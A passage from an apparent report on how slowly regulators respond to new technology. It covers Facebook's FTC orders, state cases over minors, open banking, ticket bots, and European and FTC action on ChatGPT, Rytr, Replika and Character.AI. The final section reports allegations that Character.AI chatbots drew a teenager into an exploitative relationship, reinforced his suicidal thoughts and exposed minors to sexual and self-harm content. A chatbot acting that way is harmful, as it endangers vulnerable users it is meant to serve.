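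The settlement barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' express consent before overriding their settings. Facebook also had to block access to a deleted account's material within 30 days and run a comprehensive privacy program, with an independent audit every two years for 20 years. The FTC made the order final in August 2012, after a public comment period.

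### How a consent order works

A consent order is a settlement in which a company accepts binding requirements, usually without admitting that it broke the law. To issue a complaint, the FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a violation has occurred. Once final, the order has the force of law for the company's future conduct.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which is why Facebook paid nothing in 2011. But each violation of an FTC order carried a civil penalty of up to $16,000 that year, so a company with hundreds of millions of users could in theory owe more than it was worth. The agency also has less to prove when a company breaks an order, because it can point to a specific commitment. Both facts give the company a strong reason to settle quickly.

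The order did much less to help the FTC discover violations. In 2015 Facebook learned that Aleksandr Kogan, an academic, had used a personality quiz to collect data on the friends of people who took it, and had sold the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook asked the firm to delete the data but did not appear to have a process for checking that the firm had done so, according to Privacy International's *Facebook reaches consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission*. The accounting firm PwC audited Facebook's privacy controls for that period and found them effective. The FTC confirmed an investigation only in March 2018, after newspapers reported how much data Cambridge Analytica had obtained. The eventual estimate was up to 87 million users.

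### The $5 billion penalty

The second settlement came sixteen months after those reports, on July 24, 2019. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had violated the 2012 order by deceiving users about their ability to control their personal information. Its main example was a practice it had identified in 2011, sharing users' data with their friends' apps even when the users had chosen stricter settings. It also accused Facebook of vetting developers poorly and misleading some users about facial recognition. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had told Congress that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica had deceived Facebook and that Facebook had not broken the order.

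Facebook's penalty was nearly 20 times the previous record for a privacy case, according to Hunton's *FTC Announces Record Breaking Facebook Settlement Order* (2019). A new order also created a privacy committee of independent directors and required Zuckerberg to certify the company's compliance.

The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two (Free Press, *Facebook's FTC Settlement Falls Short of the Oversight Needed*). Rohit Chopra, one of the two dissenters, argued that the violations resulted directly from Facebook's business of targeting advertisements by monitoring users (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, 2019). He objected that the settlement left this business alone, let Facebook decide how much privacy to offer, and gave its executives immunity. The other dissenter, Rebecca Slaughter, would have taken Facebook to court. She doubted that the fine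 would deter the company, whose share price had risen when news of the fine leaked (MIT Technology Review, *Forget the fine we should have taken Facebook to court*).

The settlement also resolved every consumer-protection claim against Facebook that the FTC knew about before June 12, 2019, including claims unrelated to the case. The Consumer Federation of America (2019) saw no reason for this.

The majority answered that a court would probably have awarded less and taken longer. That was a reasonable prediction given the earlier record. The share price does not disprove it, since investors may have feared a worse outcome. The release of unrelated claims is harder to defend, because the public could not assess the value of the cases it gave up.

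### What the states obtained

The FTC's settlement did not bind the states. In December 2019 Chopra told their attorneys general that "the ball really is in your court", according to Insurance Journal's *FTC Democrat Tells States* (2019). Most states settled their Cambridge Analytica claims only in August 2026, for $459 million, according to LegalTech Monitor's *Meta quietly resolves Cambridge Analytica claims as part of child safety settlement* (2026). Facebook's users had already won $725 million in a class action.

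New Mexico went to trial alone, and in September 2026 a jury found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times about data privacy, hate speech and related matters, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. For some of the statements, the jury counted one violation for each of the state's roughly 2.1 million residents, which brought the total to 43,899,720 violations. State law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, or $219 billion in total. On October 21 the judge set the penalty at $25 billion, which grows by 15 percent a year until Meta pays (Hendricks 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*).

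The penalty works out at about $570 per violation, so its size depends mostly on how many violations are counted. Meta argues that the law does not cover residents who did not use Facebook, and that the state never proved anyone saw the statements or was harmed by them. It wanted a penalty of no more than $3.4 billion, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). Legal experts think Meta has a strong chance of getting the sum reduced on appeal (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*).

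The judgment is therefore weak evidence that the FTC could have won more in 2019, but it does show that a large fine does not require a prior consent order. New Mexico's statute allows penalties for a first offense, so the state did not have to wait for Meta to commit a second.

### Privacy rules in Europe and the United States

The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it applied from May 25, 2018, more than six years after the proposal. Until then, a 1995 directive remained in force. Among the main changes, the GDPR applied directly in every member state and allowed fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Data-protection authorities have since used these powers against chatbots too.

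Enforcement took several more years. Ireland's regulator, which leads oversight of Meta because the company's European headquarters are there, imposed its largest fine, €1.2 billion, in May 2023.

The United States still has no general federal privacy law. California legislators passed a state privacy law in June 2018, within about a week of the bill's introduction, to head off a stricter ballot measure. The law took effect in January 2020, and around twenty states now have comparable laws.

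Children's data is an exception. In 1998 Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires websites to get a parent's consent before knowingly collecting personal information from a child under 13. The FTC's rule under the act took effect in April 2000. Because this rule was already in place, the agency could fine Xanga, an early social network, $1 million in September 2006, the month Facebook opened to the public.

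Updating the rule has been slower. The FTC began a review in 2010, and the resulting changes took effect in July 2013, extending the rule to photos, location and the identifiers that track people across websites. The next review began in July 2019 and led to further changes, including separate parental consent for sharing a child's data with most third parties. These took effect nearly six years later, in June 2025, even though Congress had exempted the rule from the Magnuson-Moss procedure. The FTC took about four and a half of those years to publish a proposal, so most of the delay came from deciding what to change.

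### The state cases over harm to minors

The children's privacy law does not protect teenagers' data, and it barely addresses features that keep young people scrolling. States have challenged those features under their general consumer laws. Nearly every attorney general joined an investigation of social media companies that began in 2021, according to *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta*, from the Maryland Attorney General's Office. That September, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health.

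Arkansas sued Meta in March 2023, and a coalition of states followed in October. The coalition alleged that Meta had designed its platforms to encourage compulsive use, misled the public about the risks, and collected the data of children under 13. Researchers still disagree about how much social media contributes to teenagers' mental-health problems. That disagreement was less of an obstacle to the deception claims, because a company can mislead people about a risk whose exact size is unknown.

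The first trial in the coalition's case began in Oakland on August 18, 2026. Eight days later, before Zuckerberg was due to testify, Meta settled with 47 states. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports.

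The main settlement gives users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must stop showing them like counts, and an independent auditor will monitor compliance (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026).

A settlement binds only the company that signs it, and teenagers can move to another app, so the states tied parts of Meta's settlement to whether other platforms accept similar terms. If they do, the daily limit falls to one hour and the nighttime block gets longer. Meta will pay at least $12.2 billion, and up to $17.1 billion if companies such as TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept such terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026).

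The settlement's maximum payment is about 8.5 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The FTC's 2019 penalty was about 9 percent of Facebook's revenue for the previous year, and Meta can spread the new payments over ten years. As a share of revenue, the new settlement is no harsher than the 2019 one, which the dissenting commissioners considered too weak, though its limits on the product go much further.

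New Mexico also sued Meta separately over this issue, in December 2023. A jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and imposed $375 million in penalties. The judge then ruled that Meta's conduct was a public nuisance, and his final judgment of August 6, 2026 brought the total to $942 million, according to Cibola Citizen's *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Pay $942 Million, Overhaul Youth Protections*. Minnesota, which has more than twice New Mexico's population, will get at most $307 million from the multistate deal. New Mexico's larger sum is less secure, because companies can appeal judgments but do not normally appeal settlements.

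### Australia's age limit

Australia's parliament passed a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 in November 2024, about a week after the government introduced it. The law took effect in December 2025 and requires platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube to take reasonable steps to keep children under that age from holding accounts.

Researchers led by the University of Newcastle in Australia surveyed 408 people aged 12 to 17 before the country's social media ban for under-16s and again three months after it began. At three months, more than 85 percent of those under 16 still used restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). About two-thirds had encountered some kind of age check, often one that only asked their age. Between 15 and 19 percent said they had used a fake account.

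Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16, whom the ban does not cover. If the older group shows what would have happened without the ban, the ban may have had a small effect on the younger one, but the sample is too small to say much about separate age groups. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reported similarly modest results in July, with no significant change in children's use of AI chatbots. The government defended the ban by comparing it to minimum drinking ages (iTnews, *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*, 2026). Minimum drinking ages only work if shops check customers' ages, and many platforms were still accepting the age children gave without checking it.

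### Social networks on the milestones

Lags run from September 2006, when Facebook opened to the public. Notice and enforcement are American.

| Milestone | Privacy | Harm to minors |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | September 2006 | September 2006 |
| Mass use | By 2009 | By 2009 |
| First notice | January 2010 (3 years 4 months) | 2021 (about 15 years) |
| First enforcement | November 29, 2011 (5 years 2 months) | March 2023 (16½ years) |
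| Specific rule | EU: May 2018 (11 years 8 months). US: no general federal law (more than 20 years) | Australia: December 2025 (19 years 3 months). US: apparently no federal law on platform design |
| Standing outcome | 2019 order, plus New Mexico's $25 billion judgment, which Meta is expected to appeal | Settlements with 48 states; Australia's age limit in force but widely evaded |

For privacy, the date of first notice is when the FTC wrote to EPIC that EPIC's complaint raised issues of particular interest. Canada's privacy commissioner was quicker, finding in July 2009 that Facebook had broken Canadian law.

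The lag measured for minors overstates how slow regulators were, because it starts before most of the disputed features existed. Counting from Instagram's launch in October 2010 would cut the lag to the first lawsuit to about twelve and a half years. The figure also covers only compulsive use and its effects on mental health. New York's attorney general reached a settlement with Facebook over sexual predators, an older and more familiar danger, in October 2007, thirteen months after the site opened to the public.

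## Software that invests, logs in or buys for the consumer

Facebook's users gave it information. Users of robo-advisers and account aggregators also let software act for them, by investing their money or logging in to their bank accounts with their passwords. Ticket-buying bots act for their users too, but brokers use them to pose as hundreds of separate fans.

American law already covered robo-advisers when they appeared. For aggregators, Congress called for a rule in 2010 and the responsible agency finished it in 2024, but a court has barred the agency from enforcing it. Congress outlawed the main uses of ticket bots in 2016, and federal officials brought their first case under that law in 2021.

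### How an old duty covered robo-advisers

A new client of a robo-adviser answers questions about income, goals and willingness to risk losses. The software then picks a mix of funds and keeps buying and selling without further input from the client. Betterment, one of the first robo-advisers, launched in 2010.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms, did not need a new rule for these services because the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 applies to firms that give investment advice for pay, whatever method they use. Such a firm is a fiduciary, meaning it must act in its clients' interest and disclose its conflicts of interest to them.

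The SEC's first public notice about automated tools was an investor alert in May 2015, according to Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives*. In April 2016 the Massachusetts securities regulator said that fully automated advisers might be inherently unable to carry out a fiduciary's obligations. SEC staff took a more permissive view in guidance issued on February 23, 2017, which accepted robo-advisers as fiduciaries and suggested how they could comply. The guidance covered disclosure, suitability and compliance programs, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Weighs in on Robo-Advisers*.

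A firm should tell clients that an algorithm manages their account, explain the algorithm's assumptions and limits, and test and monitor it. InvestmentNews' *SEC provides robo-adviser guidance* (2017) reported that SEC staff also asked whether firms' questionnaires collected enough information to give advice in a client's best interest. A human adviser can ask a follow-up question when a client's answers conflict, but an online form has to be designed to do so.

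### The first robo-adviser cases

The SEC brought its first two cases against robo-advisers on December 21, 2018, and settled both the same day. The larger firm, Wealthfront, managed more than $11 billion, according to SEC (2018). It offered tax-loss harvesting, the practice of selling investments that have fallen in value so that the client can deduct the loss. Clients generally cannot deduct the loss if they buy the same investment back within 30 days, which is called a wash sale. Wealthfront told clients it would monitor their accounts for wash sales but did not. It had also retweeted clients' testimonials, which the rules then prohibited, and paid bloggers for referrals, as Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *SEC Targets Two Robo-Advisers for False Disclosures* (2019) describes.

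The other firm, Hedgeable, published misleading comparisons of its results with those of two competitors. It counted only a small subset of its clients and did not use the competitors' actual trading models, according to FindKnowDo's *Robo-Advisers Settle SEC Charges for False Statements and Misleading Advertising*.

Wealthfront paid a penalty of $250,000 and Hedgeable paid $80,000. Wealthfront's penalty was about two cents for every $1,000 it managed, so it can hardly have been a deterrent by itself.

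The Schwab case was much bigger. Schwab launched its robo-adviser in March 2015 with no advisory fee. Instead it put a fixed share of each portfolio into cash at its own bank, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. The bank lent the money and kept the difference between what it earned and the interest it paid clients. The cash share ranged from 6 to 29.4 percent (InvestmentNews, *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine*, 2022), so a client with $10,000 could have had $2,940 in cash.

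Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount. Schwab had in fact set it to make up for the missing fee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Schwab Pays Record $187 Million Fine in Robo-Adviser Case* (2022). Schwab's own analyses showed that clients would earn less this way under most market conditions. In June 2022 it agreed to pay them $187 million, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). That was more than seven years after the launch and three and a half years after the end of the period the charges covered.

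The SEC could prove each of these cases by comparing what the firm told the public with what it did, much as the FTC did with Facebook's privacy promises. It did not need to show that an algorithm had made a poor investment decision. Whether software gave a particular client unsuitable advice is a harder question, which these settlements did not resolve.

The SEC proposed a rule in July 2023 on conflicts of interest in software that predicts or steers investors' behavior. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025, under new leadership.

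### Screen scraping

Account aggregators collect a customer's financial data from several institutions, often so that a budgeting app can show every balance on one screen. Companies such as Yodlee began offering this in the United States around 1999. Banks had no connection designed for the purpose, so aggregators used screen scraping, in which the customer provides a username and password and software logs in as the customer and copies data from the bank's web pages.

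Screen scraping works without the bank's cooperation, which made it useful to new companies and unpopular with banks. The customer's password usually gives the software access to everything they can see or do online, even if the app needs only one balance. The aggregator may also store thousands or millions of passwords, which makes it an attractive target for thieves.

The alternative to scraping is an application programming interface (API), a connection that the bank builds for other companies' software. The customer logs in at the bank and approves the request, so the aggregator never sees the password. By 2026 banks were moving toward APIs, but scraping was still widespread, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026). Smaller banks in particular may find APIs expensive to build and maintain. A bill in Congress, the GUARD Financial Data Act, would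 bar banks from blocking scraping unless the customer has opted out.

Newer disputes over AI shopping agents also center on whether software may log in for a customer when the site's owner objects.

### The American data-access rule

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010, gives consumers a right to electronic data about their own accounts, subject to rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which the same law created. The CFPB began work on the rules in 2016 and issued them on October 22, 2024, according to Paul Weiss' *CFPB Issues Final Open Banking Rule*.

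The rule required banks with at least $850 million in assets, and some other firms, to share up to 24 months of transactions for free with the customer or a company the customer had authorized. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025) explains that the company could use the data only as "reasonably necessary" for the service the customer had requested. Its permission lasted at most a year unless the customer renewed it. The rule also covered the details needed to start a payment.

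A Kentucky bank and two banking associations sued the same day, arguing that the CFPB had exceeded its authority. After the administration changed, the agency shifted its position repeatedly. In May 2025 it called its rule unlawful and asked the court to set it aside. In July it said it would rewrite the rule instead, and in August it published an advance notice with 36 questions. It planned to issue an interim rule first, but in January 2026 it chose full notice-and-comment rulemaking instead, as CU Times' *CFPB Shifts to Full Rulemaking for Section 1033 Rewrite* (2026) reported.

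On October 29, 2025, Judge Danny Reeves suspended the compliance dates for the open banking rule and barred the CFPB from enforcing it until the agency finishes reconsidering it. He found that the rule probably exceeded the agency's authority. The banks had also argued that they would have to spend heavily to comply with requirements that would never apply, according to Ballard Spahr's *Judge delays effective dates of CFPB’s open banking rule*. The first deadline, which had been moved from April 1 to June 30, 2026, passed without effect.

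The CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review in August 2026, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) reported. It was still under review in October, according to *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026), a guide from Bloom Credit, which sells data-sharing services. The public had not seen the text, and there would have to be a comment period before any final rule.

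The existing rule is still in the federal code, and the injunction binds only the CFPB. Consumer Finance Monitor points out that state officials might therefore argue that they can enforce the rule themselves. New York legislators have proposed a state version that would cover small businesses and carry penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

Two questions under review could change the business considerably. The first is whether banks may charge for access to consumers' data. JPMorgan Chase agreed on a pricing structure with Plaid, a leading aggregator, in September 2025, before that question was settled. The second is who counts as a consumer's "representative". The CFPB has asked whether that person or company must be a fiduciary, according to National Law Review. Robo-advisers already are fiduciaries, but a typical budgeting app is not, so a fiduciary requirement could leave many apps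 with no legal right to the data.

### Why Britain was faster

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began investigating retail banking in November 2014. In August 2016 it concluded that the largest banks did not have to compete hard enough for customers, and in February 2017 it issued a binding order. The order required the nine largest providers of current accounts to pay for a new body to write common technical standards, and then to give authorized companies access through APIs by January 13, 2018. Several banks needed extra time, but the system opened that month, three years and two months after the investigation began. The CFPB took about eight years to go from its first inquiry to a final rule.

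The main reason is that British law lets the authority impose its own remedy once it has found that a market is not competitive. The authority could apply its remedy to nine named banks, which held most of the country's accounts, and leave technical details to a body that those banks funded. The CFPB had to write one rule for a far larger and more varied set of institutions, and defend the whole rule in court.

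British banks also had less to gain from resisting. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which still bound Britain, required them to open payment accounts to licensed companies from the same date. The EU had already capped the fees that banks collect on most consumer card payments. In the United States those fees are higher, and banks could lose them when consumers pay directly from their bank accounts. The Congressional Research Service suggests that JPMorgan may have set its reportedly higher charges for payment companies to discourage such payments.

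The British order was narrower than the American rule, since it covered current accounts and left out many credit cards. The narrower scope probably helped too.

### Ticket bots and an unused law

Ticket brokers were using bots by 2002, according to a later federal indictment. A bot can buy tickets faster than a person can, and it can get around a seller's limit on tickets per customer by using many identities. New York's attorney general published a report on the problem in January 2016 and settled with several brokers that year.

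Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act in December 2016. It bans getting around the security measures that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits, and reselling tickets knowingly obtained that way. It applies to public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, as Norton Rose Fulbright explains. Unlike the FTC's general ban, it allows civil penalties for a first violation.

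Even so, the FTC took four years to bring a case. On January 14, 2021, the Justice Department filed complaints on the FTC's behalf against three New York brokers. They had used automated software to buy more than 150,000 tickets, according to State AG Report's *The Rise of the BOTS (Act)*. The settlements imposed $31 million in penalties, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million, as Pollstar's *Tickets & Touts* reported.

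The FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, in August 2025, after another four and a half years. The National Consumers League counts this as only the second time the agency had enforced the act, treating the three 2021 complaints as one action. President Trump had ordered a crackdown on ticket resale that March, so political attention seems a likelier trigger for the suit than any change in brokers' behavior.

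The FTC alleged that Key Investment Group used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, despite a limit of six, according to Claims Journal (2025). That averages fewer than six tickets per account, so each account could have looked legitimate on its own. The company replied that people had made the purchases with the help of digital tools, and that Ticketmaster knew about the tools and did not really enforce its limits.

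On April 28, 2026, Judge George Levi Russell III ruled that the act also covers purchases made without automation, and let the case continue. He did not decide whether Ticketmaster had condoned the broker's methods, The Daily Record's *Taylor Swift Eras ticket markup case* (2026) reported. In a September 2025 suit, the FTC itself accused Ticketmaster of tolerating brokers who exceed its limits. The Key Investment Group case, which included a constitutional challenge, was still running in May 2026, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*.

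In a similar case that settled later, Elite Events used hundreds of fictitious accounts to evade ticket limits at 2,400 events, according to Interspace Music's *Ticket Broker Elite Events Settles FTC BOTS Act Allegations for $300,000*. The FTC suspended all but $300,000 of a $10.7 million penalty, on condition that the owners had been honest about their finances.

The long gaps probably had several causes. Investigators need purchase records from ticket sellers to connect hundreds of false accounts to one broker, and a seller that also earns fees on resale has little reason to volunteer them. The FTC also had no deadline for using the law. Brokers faced almost no federal enforcement for most of the decade after the BOTS Act passed in 2016, so the date of the Act alone is a misleading measure of when regulation arrived.

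### Liability, permission and the cost of mistakes

Liability was clearest for robo-advisers, because a fiduciary cannot pass its duty to software. The BOTS Act likewise makes the ticket broker liable, and under Judge Russell's ruling a broker cannot avoid that liability by having people make the purchases manually.

With aggregators, several companies may be involved in one loss. The 2024 rule did not change how liability is divided among them, so existing federal rules on electronic transfers and credit cards would largely decide who pays. Those rules generally require the bank to refund a transfer the customer did not authorize, even if the password leaked from somewhere else. Banks and aggregators have tried to settle the rest by contract, with terms on insurance, audits and who compensates whom. In Britain the bank also refunds the customer first, but it has a legal right to recover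 the money from a payment company that was at fault.

Screen scraping left the weakest record of what the customer had allowed. A robo-adviser has a signed agreement and the client's answers to its questionnaire. A bank whose pages are being scraped sees only a correct password, which does not show who is logging in or what the customer agreed to. Plaid paid $58 million to settle a class action in which users said it had collected more of their data than they had knowingly approved. APIs give the bank a record and a way to cut off access, but the customer's permission can become outdated. JPMorgan complained that many data requests relied on consent a customer had given once, when opening an account, rather than on anything the customer had just asked for.

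Ticket brokers had no permission that could be recorded, and they bought tickets by disguising who was buying. The fans who lost out paid higher resale prices, but the penalties went to the government. Schwab's clients got money back, though years late. Clients of a robo-adviser still bear ordinary investment losses. To recover any of them, they would have to show that the firm had breached its duty.

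### The three kinds of software on the milestones

Lags run from first sale in the United States. For ticket bots, that is the earliest use described in the federal indictment.

| Milestone | Robo-advisers | Account aggregators | Ticket bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sale | 2010 | About 1999 | By 2002 |
| Mass use | No reliable date | By 2024, probably much earlier | Not applicable; brokers are the users |
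| First notice | May 2015 (about 5 years) | February 2001 (about 2 years) | By January 2016 (about 13 years) |
| First enforcement | December 21, 2018 (about 8½ years) | Apparently none (more than 26 years) | New York: 2016 (about 14 years). FTC: January 14, 2021 (about 18 years) |
| Specific rule | Apparently none (more than 16 years) | January 2025 (about 25 years). UK: January 2018 | December 2016 (about 14 years) |
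| Standing outcome | 1940 duty applies, with the 2017 guidance | Rule in the federal code, but the CFPB cannot enforce it; new proposal under review in October 2026 | Law in force, with a few cases since 2021 |

The 2001 notice to aggregators came from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and addressed only banks that offered aggregation themselves. Treating the CFPB's first inquiry, in 2016, as the first response would lengthen that lag to about 17 years. But the CFPB did not open until 2011, so for the first 12 of those years no agency had its combination of powers. By 2024, at least 100 million Americans had authorized a company to use their financial data, well over one in ten adults.

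The date for the ticket-bot law is that of the federal law, and some states had banned the bots earlier. The aggregator rule counts as a specific rule because, like the click-to-cancel rule, it formally took effect, although no bank ever had to comply with it.

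## Chatbots and AI companions

Italy restricted ChatGPT 120 days after its release, using an existing privacy law. Among the earlier cases, only the Galaxy Note7 recall was clearly quicker. But some of the early action against AI tools has not lasted. A court annulled the fine that Italy later imposed on OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the FTC withdrew one of its first orders against a generative AI tool after the agency's leadership changed.

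Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, were on sale for more than five years before a regulator acted against one. Several American states now have laws specifically for these chatbots.

### Italy's restriction of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. On March 20, 2023, a data breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, issued an emergency order that temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy.

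The Garante based its objections on the GDPR, which requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent, and to tell people what it does with the data. It said OpenAI had not informed people and seemed to have no legal basis for using their data to train its models. The Garante (2024) noted in a later decision that ChatGPT also gave some inaccurate information about people and had no age filter, even though OpenAI meant it for users over 13.

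The order restricted OpenAI's use of data, and OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains. In April the authority offered to suspend the restriction if OpenAI adopted a list of measures by the end of the month, according to the Garante's *ChatGPT*. The authority lifted the restriction after 29 days, on April 28.

Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists the main changes OpenAI made. The company expanded its privacy policy and showed it to people before they signed up. It created a form for objecting to the use of personal data and a way to have inaccurate information erased. It also let users throughout Europe keep their chats out of the training data, so Italy's order changed the service in other countries too. In Italy, OpenAI began asking users to confirm their age.

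These changes were fairly easy to make. They did not settle whether OpenAI could lawfully train its models on personal data from the web, and users could still lie about their age.

### The annulled fine

The Garante kept investigating and fined OpenAI €15 million on November 2, 2024. It announced the decision that December, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported. The authority found that OpenAI had trained its models without a legal basis, explained itself poorly to users, and failed to verify users' ages or report the March 2023 breach. OpenAI had also not run the public information campaign the authority demanded in 2023, so the authority ordered a new six-month campaign.

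The Court of Rome suspended this decision in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court ruled that Italy was the wrong country to decide the case, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The GDPR gives cross-border cases to the regulator where a company has its main European office, as with Meta in Ireland. OpenAI had no recognized European office when the Garante first acted. Ireland recognized OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary on February 15, 2024, more than eight months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but the court held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland (ADVANT Nctm, *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order*, 2026). Other national authorities had already sent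 their files there.

The allegations remain open, and Ireland does not appear to have decided on them by late 2026. The ruling also makes Italy's approach harder to repeat. Once an AI company has a recognized European office, other countries' authorities can usually no longer fine it for cross-border practices. They can still take urgent temporary measures, so another quick restriction is more likely than another Italian fine.

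### The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI

In March 2023, FTC staff warned that chatbots and other generative tools can be used to deceive people. That July, the Washington Post reported that the agency had sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand. The FTC asked about a data breach that March and false statements ChatGPT had made about real people.

The demand appears to have led to no public action in more than three years. The FTC often closes investigations without an announcement, so it is unclear whether this one ended or became part of the wider investigation of AI developers described in CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

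### The Rytr order and its reversal

The FTC did act against a smaller company, Rytr, which sells software that drafts text for subscribers. One of the software's options wrote customer reviews. On September 25, 2024, the agency published a complaint and a proposed settlement as part of Operation AI Comply, a group of AI cases. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, according to Hogan Lovells, and the FTC alleged that the option's "likely only use" was to produce fake ones.

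The complaint alleged that Rytr had given other people the means to deceive consumers. It also alleged that offering the option was an unfair practice, because the option could produce any number of reviews without regard for accuracy and had little or no legitimate use. The settlement banned Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews.

The two Republican commissioners at the time, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson argued that the same theory would condemn anyone who makes pencils, printers or other tools that someone might use in a false advertisement. He also warned against "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle." The Democratic majority approved the final order on December 16, 2024, five weeks before the new administration took office.

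Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. In July the White House told the FTC, in its AI Action Plan, to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC set the Rytr order aside on December 22, 2025, after 371 days. According to Inside Privacy, this was the FTC's first action under the plan.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* follows the dissents closely. It says a supplier can be liable for its customers' deception if it wrote the deceptive marketing itself, if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law. The commission found that the complaint fit none of these situations. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, and it acknowledged that a subscriber could use the software to draft an honest one.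 The unfairness claim failed too, because the complaint did not show that consumers were likely to be harmed.

Ferguson had raised these serious objections before the 2024 election, so the White House plan does not fully explain the reversal. But the commission relied on the same complaint both times, and its majority had changed in between. No court ruled on either view, because Rytr settled in 2024 and then consented to the withdrawal.

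A consent order is easier to undo than a rule, which the FTC can normally repeal only after public comment. The FTC needed only a vote and the company's agreement to drop the Rytr order. Its new leadership still defended in court the click-to-cancel rule it had inherited. In the Rytr decision, it also cited with approval the FTC's order against DoNotPay, a company that had advertised a "robot lawyer". The commission was still willing to pursue companies that exaggerate what their AI can do, but much less willing to hold them responsible for how customers might use it.

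### Replika and Character.AI

Replika, an app released in 2017, lets users create a virtual friend or romantic partner. On February 2, 2023, eight weeks before its order on ChatGPT, the Garante ordered Replika's American developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. The regulator cited the lack of any real age check and the risks to children and emotionally fragile people.

In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million, partly for inadequate age verification (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). PPC Land describes OpenAI's annulled penalty as the only GDPR fine imposed over the launch of a generative AI product, but this seems to overlook the fine over Replika.

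Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022. Its users talk to characters, many of them created by other users. The characters include celebrities, cartoon figures and supposed therapists. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son. The suit alleged that the chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Several states then began investigating, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Texas had announced its investigation by December 2024.

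On January 8, 2026, Kentucky filed what was apparently the first state lawsuit against a companion-chatbot company. It accused Character.AI and its two founders of marketing the service as safe for young people while exposing them to sexual content and material about self-harm. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) notes that some chatbot characters came from children's programs such as Paw Patrol and Bluey. The state is seeking $2,000 for each willful violation.

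Kentucky may find it hard to collect a penalty. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A state can generally pursue a consumer case against a bankrupt company, but it can collect a penalty only through the bankruptcy process.

On November 24, a coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of Character.AI chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Character.AI had voluntarily restricted what minors could do on the service, and the states feared that a buyer of the company might lift those restrictions.

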